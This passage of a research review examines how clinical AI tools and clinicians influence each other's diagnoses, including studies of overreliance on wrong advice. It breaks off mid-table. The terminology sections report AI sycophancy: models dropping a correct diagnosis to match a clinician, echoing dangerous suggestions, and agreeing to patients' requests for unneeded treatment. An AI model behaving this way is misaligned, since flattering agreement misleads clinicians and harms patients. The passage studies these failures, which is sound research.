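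The trial team described clinicians anchoring on the model and the model anchoring on clinicians. Using the same term for both makes it clear that influence can run both ways, but the analogy with human anchoring is loose. As Martínez and Martínez note, even an arbitrary number can anchor a person. Greater overlap could mean that the model was stuck on the first diagnosis it read or that it was giving weight to a physician's opinion. Researchers could test this by attributing the same list to a source with no authority and seeing whether the overlap persisted. The term "content steering" avoids the problem because it makes no claim about the mechanism. Several researchers, including Lopez and Everett, worked on both studies.

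### Conformist models, dogmatic models and acquiescence

Lopez and colleagues also describe how models respond when a simulated clinician argues for a different diagnosis from the one the model chose. *Corrigibility* is the share of initially wrong diagnoses that the model corrects when the clinician argues for the right one. (In AI safety, the word usually means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down.) *Resilience* is the share of initially correct diagnoses that the model keeps when the clinician argues for a wrong one, and *susceptibility* is 1 minus resilience.

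A *conformist* model defers to the clinician whether the clinician is right or wrong, and a *dogmatic* model keeps its own answer in both cases. Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B was the clearest conformist, with 100% corrigibility and 99.6% susceptibility. The reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-80B was dogmatic, with 11.9% corrigibility and 6.6% susceptibility.

These labels describe a tendency over many cases, so a single conversation can't establish either. They also show why a model can hold firm without usefully challenging a clinician. Suppose the model has diagnosed the woman with pneumonia from her X-ray, and a colleague then notices her calf and argues for embolism. A conformist model will switch to embolism, the correct diagnosis, while a dogmatic model will probably keep pneumonia. The dogmatic model then continues to support the first physician's mistake, even though it hasn't deferred to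 anyone.

Other researchers measure similar behaviour under other names. Xiao and colleagues use "belief stability under pressure" for the share of initially correct diagnoses that a model still holds at the last turn. Kim and colleagues' "Resistance" measures how far a model departs from the user's position at each turn. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes models as "persuaded", including in tests where the prompt includes a physician's disagreement but no reason for it.

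*Acquiescence* has at least two uses. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which simulates emergency care, the acquiescence rate is the share of encounters in which a model playing the doctor agrees, under pressure from the patient, to provide treatment that the patient doesn't need. Agreeing to treat counts as acquiescence whatever the model has concluded about the diagnosis.

The other use is closer to this section's question. *Healthcare acquiescence problem and related terminology* (2026), another research log entry, records the phrase "acquiescence problem" from a journal article about AI systems that passively confirm clinicians' hypotheses instead of challenging them. This would cover the antibiotic query, where the model accepted "pneumonia" without comment. The log contrasts passive acquiescence with sycophancy, which it treats as deliberate agreement, but the medical definitions of sycophancy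 do not require intent. "Acquiescence problem" describes the failure well, but the term is not widely used and has no standard test.

### False confirmation and false conflict

These two terms arose from a debate about second opinions. The ethicists Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed that a physician should consult a second physician when an AI system disagrees with them, but need do nothing more when it agrees. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, replied that agreement needs justification too, because two parties can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence. They also pointed out that the AI would save no time if every agreement required another physician's opinion.

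Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI second opinion*, a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argued that the dispute turned on how often the physician and the AI are wrong together. They called this *false confirmation*. The vocabulary comes from Rikard Rosenbacke's doctoral research, and his thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), reprints the paper's three definitions:

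- A **false confirmation error** occurs when the physician and the AI agree and both are wrong.
- A **false conflict error** occurs when the physician is right and the AI is wrong.
- A **true conflict error** occurs when the physician is wrong and the AI is right.

The definitions of the two conflict errors are incomplete, because a physician who ignores wrong advice has made no error. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler corrected this in a letter in *Nature Communications* the same year. A false conflict error now requires the physician to abandon a correct diagnosis, and a true conflict error requires them to override the AI's correct diagnosis. In the woman's case, a false conflict error would occur if the physician correctly suspected an embolism but dropped the idea because the image reader returned "pneumonia likely".

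The paper's abstract describes false confirmation as an AI "validating" a wrong decision, which makes it sound as if the AI had responded to the physician. The paper's simulation assumes the opposite. It treats the two judgements as independent, as they would be in an ideal blind second opinion, and multiplies the error rates:

false confirmation rate = (1 − AI accuracy) × (1 − physician accuracy)

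The letter applied this to a study of melanoma diagnosis in which the AI was wrong 19.6% of the time and clinicians working alone 33.8% of the time, and predicted that both would be wrong in 6.6% of diagnoses. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, then published the study's counts. Clinician and AI were both initially wrong in 150 of 1,508 diagnoses, or 9.9%, about one and a half times the predicted rate. Wies and colleagues describe the two sets of judgements as independent because the clinicians made theirs without AI advice. The procedure was independent in that sense, but the errors overlapped more than chance would predict, probably because some skin lesions are hard for both.

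If the AI had deferred by repeating each clinician's diagnosis, every clinician error would have become a false confirmation, raising the rate much further, to 33.8%. The formula therefore can't estimate the risk from a sycophantic model.

Wies and colleagues also added a *true confirmation error*, in which the physician and the AI are both right at first but the physician switches to a wrong diagnosis. They added four matching outcomes in which the physician ends up right. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a lung cancer study, has since used all eight categories.

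False confirmation describes an outcome, which could happen in several ways in the embolism case. It occurs without sycophancy if the hazy patch misleads the physician and the image reader separately. If the language model drops embolism to match the physician, the result is both false confirmation and sycophancy.

A related term, "false consensus", covers agreement among AI agents that simulate a team of specialists. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) recommends giving little weight to a later agent that merely restates the first one's interpretation. If agents labelled "radiologist", "pulmonologist" and "emergency physician" all repeat "pneumonia", they have provided one opinion, unless the later ones re-examined the findings.

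### The terms side by side

The table includes automation bias for comparison. "Who errs first" refers to the situation the term usually describes.

| Term | Field | Who errs first | Who yields | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Language-model research | The user | The model | The model gives the user's wrong answer, often after giving or being able to give the right one |
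| Content steering | Evaluation of clinical AI | Possibly nobody | The model | More of the clinician's items in the model's "own" analysis than in a run without them |
| AI anchoring | Trials of clinical workflows | Possibly nobody | The model | More overlap when the clinician's answer goes in first |
| Harmful echoing | Evaluation of clinical AI | The clinician | The model | The clinician's dangerous suggestion reappears in the model's plan |
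| Conformist model | Evaluation of clinical AI | Either | The model | The model switches after good and bad arguments alike |
| Dogmatic model | Evaluation of clinical AI | Either | Nobody | The model rarely switches after any argument |
| Acquiescence | Simulated emergency care | The patient, by requesting unneeded treatment | The model | The model agrees to provide the treatment |
| False confirmation | Medical ethics | Both, separately | Nobody, under the original assumption | Two matching wrong diagnoses |
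| False conflict error | Medical ethics | The AI | The clinician | The clinician drops a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong one |
| Automation bias | Human factors | The system | The clinician | The clinician follows the system despite evidence against it |

### Why the system's agreement is not automation bias

The familiar term "automation bias" doesn't fit the pneumonia case, even though a physician and a computer made an error together. Automation bias is a human tendency, and it requires a recommendation for the person to accept. The physician diagnosed pneumonia before opening the program, so if either deferred to the other, it was the model.

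Much of the established vocabulary has the same limitation. An AHRQ brief on AI in diagnosis lists automation complacency, confirmation bias and functional fixedness (difficulty thinking beyond the most obvious solution), all of which happen to clinicians. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then with AI help. They studied the effect of a matching AI estimate as confirmation bias in the pathologist. That is a reasonable way to study the person, but it does not explain why the system produced a matching answer.

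When a physician and a model agree, comparing their answers before and after each received the other's shows whether either yielded. A physician who switches from embolism to pneumonia after reading the model's output has yielded to the model. The model has yielded if its leading diagnosis changes in the same way after it receives the physician's note. If neither answer changed, they agreed from the start, probably because of the evidence they shared.

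Both can happen in the same case. The model repeats the physician's diagnosis, and the physician then dismisses the swollen calf because the output matches that diagnosis. This may be confirmation bias, since the output supports an existing belief, or automation bias, if the output led the physician to discount evidence they would otherwise have acted on. The night physician, who had no prior opinion and accepts the model's summary over the signs in the woman's leg, shows automation bias more clearly. The summary may also anchor the night physician's judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) treats anchoring as a related but separate bias.

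The wrong label can lead to the wrong remedy, such as training clinicians to trust software less when they made the error before consulting it. For conformist models, Lopez and colleagues suggest getting the model's list before entering the clinician's opinion, which addresses the model's part in the error.

### Tools that never ask

Older decision support could leave a wrong diagnosis unchallenged without agreeing with it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the conventional arrangement "transactional". The system produces an output, and the clinician accepts, rejects or modifies it. The clinician doesn't have to tell the system their own diagnosis.

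The allergy alert and the standard pneumonia order set both fail to catch the physician's error in this way. Cautious design could not have made either less sycophantic, because neither assesses opinions.

None of the language-model terms describes this. Sycophancy requires a view the model can agree with, and content steering requires clinical content it can absorb. The two-run test would find no steering in the allergy alert, since adding the physician's diagnosis to the notes would not change its output. "False confirmation" doesn't fit well because the alert offers no diagnosis that could match the physician's. The human-factors term "omission error" refers to the physician's lapse rather than the tool's. The clearest description is that the tool does not check diagnoses. Fixing that means adding a function, as designers of critiquing systems did when they made the clinician's own plan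 an input.

The sepsis score that rises when the physician orders blood cultures falls between these cases. Its inputs include no stated opinion, so the usual definitions of sycophancy exclude it, yet the physician's suspicion still affects the result. An evaluator could slightly adapt the comparison behind content steering by calculating the score with and without the physician's orders. The difference would show how much of the apparent warning came from the physician.

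## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Researchers measure overreliance by giving clinicians a system's wrong answer and counting how many accept it. Estimates of how often clinicians end up wrong after wrong advice range from about a third of cases to about four fifths. Much of that range comes from differences in what the studies measured and the comparisons they used, so no single figure is an adequate answer.

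### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. There was no real AI, and the researchers controlled the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

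| Radiologists | Number | Correct category after a right suggestion | Correct category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The five most experienced readers did best, but even they were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, and Dratsch was surprised that the suggestions affected them at all, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the system when it suggested a category that was too high.

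The fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% probably overstates the harm done by wrong advice, though people often cite it as a measure of that harm. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones and included no unaided mammogram readings. Right suggestions probably raised accuracy above what the readers would have managed alone. If inexperienced readers would have scored 60% unaided, for example, wrong advice would account for 40 points of the gap and right advice for the other 20. Sánchez adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40 cases, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient.

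In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The result for very experienced readers is more encouraging than the mammography result, but the study had too few readers to establish that experience protects against following wrong advice.

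A system can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. These additional misses are omission errors, which a study will not count if it only tests how clinicians respond to wrong suggestions.

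### Physicians and a chatbot with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional references, or both. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

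Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored each participant's diagnoses, supporting evidence and proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

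These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Only half the cases in the flawed group had a planted error, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points. As in the mammography experiment, though, the comparison group had good advice, so part of the difference comes from the flawed group not getting that help.

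Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) replied that any inaccurate information has this effect. If they are right, the trial shows an effect of misinformation in general, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for it.

The trial cannot settle the dispute, because both of its groups received advice from the same model. It would need another group that reads identical wrong recommendations but believes a colleague wrote them. If scores fall equally under both labels, the reply is correct. If they fall further under ChatGPT's name, the AI label adds to the effect. A group with no recommendations would also show how well physicians handle the cases alone. Since consulting the advice was voluntary, the researchers would need to record who opened it. Physicians might open a chatbot's answer more readily than a colleague's note, and so follow more wrong advice without trusting the chatbot more.

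In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether the stated source of advice affects how clinicians diagnose chest X-rays. Participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight cases with advice attached, and the advice was wrong in two. Human experts produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Participants were much less accurate after wrong advice than after right advice, and the stated source made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but this had no detectable effect on their diagnoses.

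That result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view, but the experiment varied only the advice's supposed author. A chatbot can produce a page of fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, and physicians may find that harder to dismiss than a short comment on an X-ray. Testing this would require varying the text too.

Gaube and colleagues also found large differences between individuals. Each physician received wrong advice on only two cases. About 42% of the internal and emergency physicians and 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both, while 17% and 28%, respectively, diagnosed both correctly. Some of the physicians who misdiagnosed both would have done so without any advice.

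### How much of the agreement is coincidence?

A clinician may give the same wrong answer as an AI system without having followed its advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation study in breast imaging, counted a resident's response as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. That definition includes residents who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

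Even clinicians who haven't seen an AI system's wrong advice can often make the same error. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family physicians in Madrid hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses for every consultation, but the physicians saw them in only 140, selected at random. When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where its suggestions were visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where they were hidden.

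After adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion raised the rate by 17 percentage points (confidence interval about −3 to +37), so the true effect could be large or absent. Reporting only the 57% would make the advice appear responsible for more than three times as many errors as this estimate does.

The cases were deliberately hard, which helps explain why so many errors coincided. The assistant worked from the conversation alone, and the simulated patients answered only what the physician asked, so the physician and the assistant both missed any clue the physician did not ask about. This may be another reason the errors coincided.

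### Counting who changes their mind

Researchers can remove much of this ambiguity by recording the clinician's answer before showing the system's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, an LLM-based assistant that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. They answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own. CORA's wrong answers were its own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers.

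The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 87. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

Those totals don't show whether the physicians relied on CORA appropriately, because they don't include whether CORA was right. Schemmer and colleagues developed the concept of *appropriate reliance*, which means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments designed to measure it. They explain that a simple agreement rate is inadequate because someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well without judging any of its advice. They found no consensus on which measures to use instead. Participants in 20 of the experiments were novices.

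Chanda and colleagues used Schemmer's two measures. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often the physician adopted the AI's answer when the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often the physician kept the right answer when the AI was wrong. The woman has an embolism, so her case counts towards RAIR if the physician first suspects pneumonia and the software proposes embolism, and towards RSR if the physician first suspects embolism and the software proposes pneumonia.

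The published counts are enough to sort all 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The two rates are then:

RAIR = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

RSR = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

A physician who always copied CORA would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who always ignored it would have the reverse. Perfect judgement would give 100% on both. The physicians missed about a third of their chances to correct a wrong answer with CORA's help, and gave up about a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted. The RSR estimate is less certain, with a confidence interval from 51% to 78%, because CORA contradicted a correct answer only 48 times.

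Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were discriminating, since they moved towards right advice (64%) much more often than away from a right answer after wrong advice (35%). That describes the outcome fairly, but it may not mean the physicians were good at judging advice. A physician who starts with the right answer probably knows the topic better and holds the answer more firmly, and so would resist contradiction more often even without examining what CORA wrote.

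Of the 23 correct answers that physicians changed to wrong ones, 17 were changed after CORA contradicted them and six after CORA agreed with them. Changes after agreement made up a larger share of the lost answers in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), where clinicians assessed ear images 1,300 times. They corrected 384 errors and lost 46 correct diagnoses, and in 33 of those 46 the AI had matched the clinician's correct first diagnosis. Wies, Hauser and Brinker call such cases true confirmation errors. They may come from second thoughts or from something else on the screen, but the clinicians were not following a wrong diagnosis, so a raw count of lost answers overstates overreliance.

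Neither RAIR nor RSR includes the 44 decisions in which the physician and CORA were both wrong at the start. These made up nearly half of CORA's 92 wrong answers, and the physician did not reach the correct answer in any of them. The woman whose physician and software both diagnose pneumonia belongs in this group, so an evaluation that reports only the two rates will omit her case. Measuring how the software's agreement affects such a physician requires a different experiment.

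### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

The overall RSR was 65%, but it varied with whether the physician thought CORA's citations supported its wrong answer. When the physician judged that none did, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%). When at least one seemed to, they kept it in only 8 of 23 (35%).

Apparent support was useful when CORA was right. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer switched to the correct one in 93 of 121 decisions (77%) when they saw a supporting citation, and in 17 of 50 (34%) when they did not.

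It was reasonable for the physicians to pay attention to citations, since CORA was right 93% of the time on questions where most of them found at least one citation supportive, compared with 66% on the others. But a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the fact that would establish the answer. In the woman's case, an assistant might answer "pneumonia" and cite a guideline passage listing fever, cough and a patch on the X-ray as typical signs. The passage would be accurate and relevant, but it wouldn't rule out a clot. Chanda and colleagues suspect that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable or already verified.

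The experiment doesn't establish that the citations caused the physicians to give in. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have rated its sources generously. The researchers did not vary the quality of the citations or show any group the answers without them. The 35% figure is also based on 23 decisions, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues propose a better test, which would pair both right and wrong answers with supporting evidence, evidence that merely matches the topic, contradictory evidence, or no evidence.

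The study procedure may have made the physicians more careful than usual, because they had to assess every cited passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, before they could finalise an answer. A clinician between patients might glance at the citations without opening any of them.

### What an average leaves out

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions and could change each answer after receiving help from GPT-4. Half saw a white man play the patient and half saw a Black woman, both using the same script. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman.

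The trial shows that physicians will change their minds, and they mostly did so for the better. But the averages are net figures, so a physician who corrects two answers and changes one from right to wrong gains as much as a physician who corrects one and makes no new errors. The trial also did not include physicians who reconsidered their answers without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

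Many of the improvements came from one question, where the correct answer was to give full-dose aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose this answer, while 62% preferred a stress test within two or three days. GPT-4's prepared response recommended the emergency department. Goh and colleagues report that when they repeated the prompts on ChatGPT versions available in May 2024, the model sometimes recommended the stress test. With that response, physicians who were just as open to advice would have received support for their original mistake, and the few who had been right would have had a reason to abandon the correct answer.

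Clinicians can score higher on average accuracy by copying an AI's answers without thinking. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). If every physician had copied its answer, they would have scored about five points higher than they did, but they would have given up all 48 of their own correct answers that CORA contradicted. If they had always recognised whether their own answer or CORA's was right, they would have scored 94%.

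| Strategy | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore CORA | 0% | 100% | 70.8% |
| What the physicians did | 64.3% | 64.6% | 82.6% |
| Always copy CORA | 100% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Always pick the right answer of the two | 100% | 100% | 94.0% |

Some medical errors do more harm than others, so the 36 fewer wrong answers that would result from always copying CORA don't by themselves justify the policy. In an average, correcting the treatment of a mild rash offsets abandoning a correct diagnosis of melanoma, although the melanoma error can do far more harm. If everyone in a clinic copies the system, the clinic also loses its chance to catch the system's mistakes.

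Averages can also hide differences between easy and hard cases. In the Madrid simulation, physicians with the assistant listed the correct diagnosis in a larger share of consultations, by an adjusted 12 percentage points. The gain was about 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases, but in the easiest quarter physicians did about 8 points worse with the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this as a lead for further research. They defined difficulty by how often unassisted physicians failed, so a case that those physicians happened to get wrong would count as hard and then appear to benefit from the assistant.

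Few clinical studies publish enough detail to show how often wrong AI advice leads clinicians to abandon a correct decision. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI-based decision support. Only 13 separated their results by whether the AI was right, and only two measured how often clinicians agreed with it when it was wrong.

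### From planted errors to practice

The number of patients who lose a correct diagnosis to bad advice depends on how often the advice is wrong, as well as on how clinicians respond to it:

harmful reversals per decision = share of advice that is wrong × share of those cases in which the clinician was right at first × share of those in which the clinician gives up the right answer

For CORA, this is 12.5% × 52.2% × 35.4% = 2.3%, or 17 reversals in 736 decisions. In most experiments, however, researchers choose the first factor themselves.

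Researchers usually set the AI's error rate high so that participants will encounter errors. If a system erred once in a hundred cases and each physician saw 16, most physicians would never encounter one. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), an experiment with chest X-rays, made a quarter of its AI recommendations wrong to imitate a mostly reliable system while leaving enough errors to study. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of warnings for physicians, put errors in three of six cases.

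| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 (30%) | Planted |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 (25%) | Planted |
| Qazi and colleagues, flawed group | 3 of 6 (50%) | Planted |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 98 of 260 (38%) | The system's own, on deliberately hard cases |
| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 (12.5%) | The system's own |

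If a system with CORA's users erred in 1% of cases and the other two shares stayed the same, harmful reversals would fall from 2.3% of decisions to about 0.2%. Better models do have lower error rates. With CORA's search tools, GPT-5 correctly answered 93% of the questions in the wider dermatology benchmark.

But the other shares would probably change. Participants who notice several errors in an afternoon may become suspicious and start checking, whereas months of correct answers would encourage learned carelessness. Dratsch and colleagues' ten correct suggestions were a very short version of such a history. Studies with planted errors therefore overstate how often clinicians meet wrong advice, and may understate how readily they accept it when it is rare.

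Planted errors also fall on different cases from natural ones. Systems tend to make mistakes on questions that are hard for people too. In the CORA study, physicians were initially wrong on 48% of the questions that CORA got wrong, compared with 27% of those it got right. If investigators plant an error in a case that the model would otherwise solve, the physician may have been able to solve it too, so the wrong advice could change more correct diagnoses than a natural error would.

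Real clinics differ from these experiments in other ways. Physicians can order another test, ask a colleague or check on the patient the next morning, but they also have less time and face interruptions. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a newer trial, looked for copying in practice by comparing notes from physicians with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's text wholesale. This result does not give a rate of overreliance, because a few physicians could have accepted serious errors without changing the overall character of the notes. Measuring that rate in a working clinic would require a record of what each physician thought before seeing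 the advice and a diagnosis confirmed by later evidence.

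## What does agreement do to a clinician who is wrong?

The physician thinks the woman with the clot has pneumonia, and the software also returns "pneumonia". The wrong diagnosis stays the same, so a before-and-after comparison would show no effect. But the physician may now be more confident in it and less inclined to examine her leg. Medical ethicists call this false confirmation. *AI and XAI second opinion* says such errors "seem exceedingly difficult to detect".

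### Errors that a count of changed answers leaves out

Many studies measure reliance by counting changed answers. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, for example, reports that clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of the 499 assessments (79%) where it differed from their own. This count leaves out the other 801 assessments, in which the two diagnoses matched from the start, so it misses any mistakes the clinician and the AI shared.

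When an AI agrees with a clinician who is wrong, the error can easily go uncorrected. In the melanoma data from Wies and colleagues, the clinician and the AI were both wrong at first on 150 diagnoses, and the clinician kept the wrong answer in 131 of them. Those 131 made up nearly a third of all the wrong diagnoses that remained after clinicians saw the AI's advice. Clinicians switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about half as often, 64 times.

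Corrections were even rarer in a study by Rosenbacke. Eleven physicians from Swedish hospitals judged which of ten young children would have recurrent ear infections, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with an explanation of how the AI weighed each risk factor. The AI was right about six of the ten children. The physicians' initial answers matched the AI's wrong predictions 24 times. They changed none of those answers after seeing the predictions, and corrected one after seeing the explanations.

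Rosenbacke attributes about two thirds of all errors to false confirmation, but that share appears to include answers that physicians first got right and then changed on the AI's advice. Of the 52 wrong answers at the second stage, 24 (46%) were errors that physician and AI shared from the start. An AI that is wrong for four in ten children also produces far more shared errors than an accurate one would.

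None of these counts shows that agreement did any harm, because people who look at a case twice usually give the same answer both times, with or without software. Agreement would do harm if it stopped clinicians from correcting errors they would have corrected alone. Clinicians can correct such errors, since they fixed 19 of the 150 shared melanoma errors. To measure how many corrections agreement prevented, researchers would need a group that reassesses the same cases without AI, and neither the melanoma study nor Rosenbacke's had one.

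### Confidence rises while the answer stays the same

Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, recorded confidence as well as answers. Twelve dermatologists each classified 100 images of skin lesions as melanoma or a harmless mole. They later saw each image again with their own earlier answer, a classifier's answer and the classifier's confidence in it.

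| Who was right at first | Dermatologist's confidence alone | Confidence with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 67.9% | 80.3% |
| Neither | 62.3% | 69.8% |
| Only the dermatologist | 63.2% | 47.9% |
| Only the classifier | 60.8% | 46.0% |

When the dermatologist and the AI were both wrong, the dermatologists kept their answer 99% of the time and became more confident in it. Both were wrong on only about seven images per dermatologist. Average confidence over all images rose only from 65.0% to 66.8%, because the rises after agreement and the falls after disagreement nearly cancelled out.

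The screen also showed the classifier's confidence, which averaged 36% when it and the dermatologist were both wrong, compared with 75% when both were right. Dermatologists' confidence still rose when both were wrong, though by less than when both were right, so some of them may have treated the low figure as a warning. Seeing the images a second time may explain part of the increase, but it does not explain why confidence fell whenever the classifier disagreed.

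This pattern may help reconcile some conflicting results. Jackson and colleagues found that wrong advice usually lowered clinicians' confidence in their decisions. But in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study of 50 general practitioners assessing skin lesions, wrong advice cut the rate of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points while confidence rose by 5.7 points. Wrong advice tends to lower confidence when it contradicts the clinician and raise it when it agrees, and an average over all wrong advice combines the two effects. Many of the general practitioners also adopted the wrong answer, and so agreed with the system in the end.

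Radiology residents showed the same effect on a larger set of readings. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents assessed mammograms of 223 breasts alone, then again at least four weeks later with AI output and their own earlier scores. Out of 2,230 readings, they changed the BI-RADS category in 216 and only their confidence in 325. A study that recorded only categories would have missed 60% of the readings in which category or confidence changed.

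When readers saw the cases again with AI, the share of readings with a confidence score of 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 70% to 81%, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. The standard was the experts' joint opinion, not biopsy results. The study did not include a second reading without AI, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the case again.

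The residents also gave a reason for each change. When they changed only their confidence, they chose "trust in AI over initial judgment" in 271 of 325 readings (83%), and in only 18 readings they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed the category, the two reasons were about equally common. Cîrlig and colleagues suggest that in many of the confidence-only changes, residents were passively reassured and did not look at the image again.

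That interpretation is plausible, but the form offered only three reasons, and none of them meant "the AI agreed with me". A resident who kept their own category had not really trusted the AI *over* it, so may have picked the third reason, "other/unclear". Cîrlig and colleagues' counts also imply that 200 of the 325 confidence-only changes concerned breasts in which the AI found nothing, and an empty result can reassure a reader too.

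### Do clinicians give more weight to advice that agrees with them?

Rosbach and colleagues tested this by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked unaided, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model, including its actual mistakes. Errors in these estimates can affect treatment, because genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour DNA and may miss a mutation if a pathologist overestimates that share.

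The researchers focused on cases where the expert's first and final estimates were both more than five percentage points off. In some of these, the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In the rest, it was further away. For each group, the researchers calculated how strongly the final estimate depended on the expert's first estimate and on the AI's. A weight of 0.60 on the AI means the final estimate rises by 0.6 points for each additional point in the AI's estimate.

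| AI's estimate | Cases | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on the AI | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, and wrong in the same direction | 78 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| Further away | 139 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

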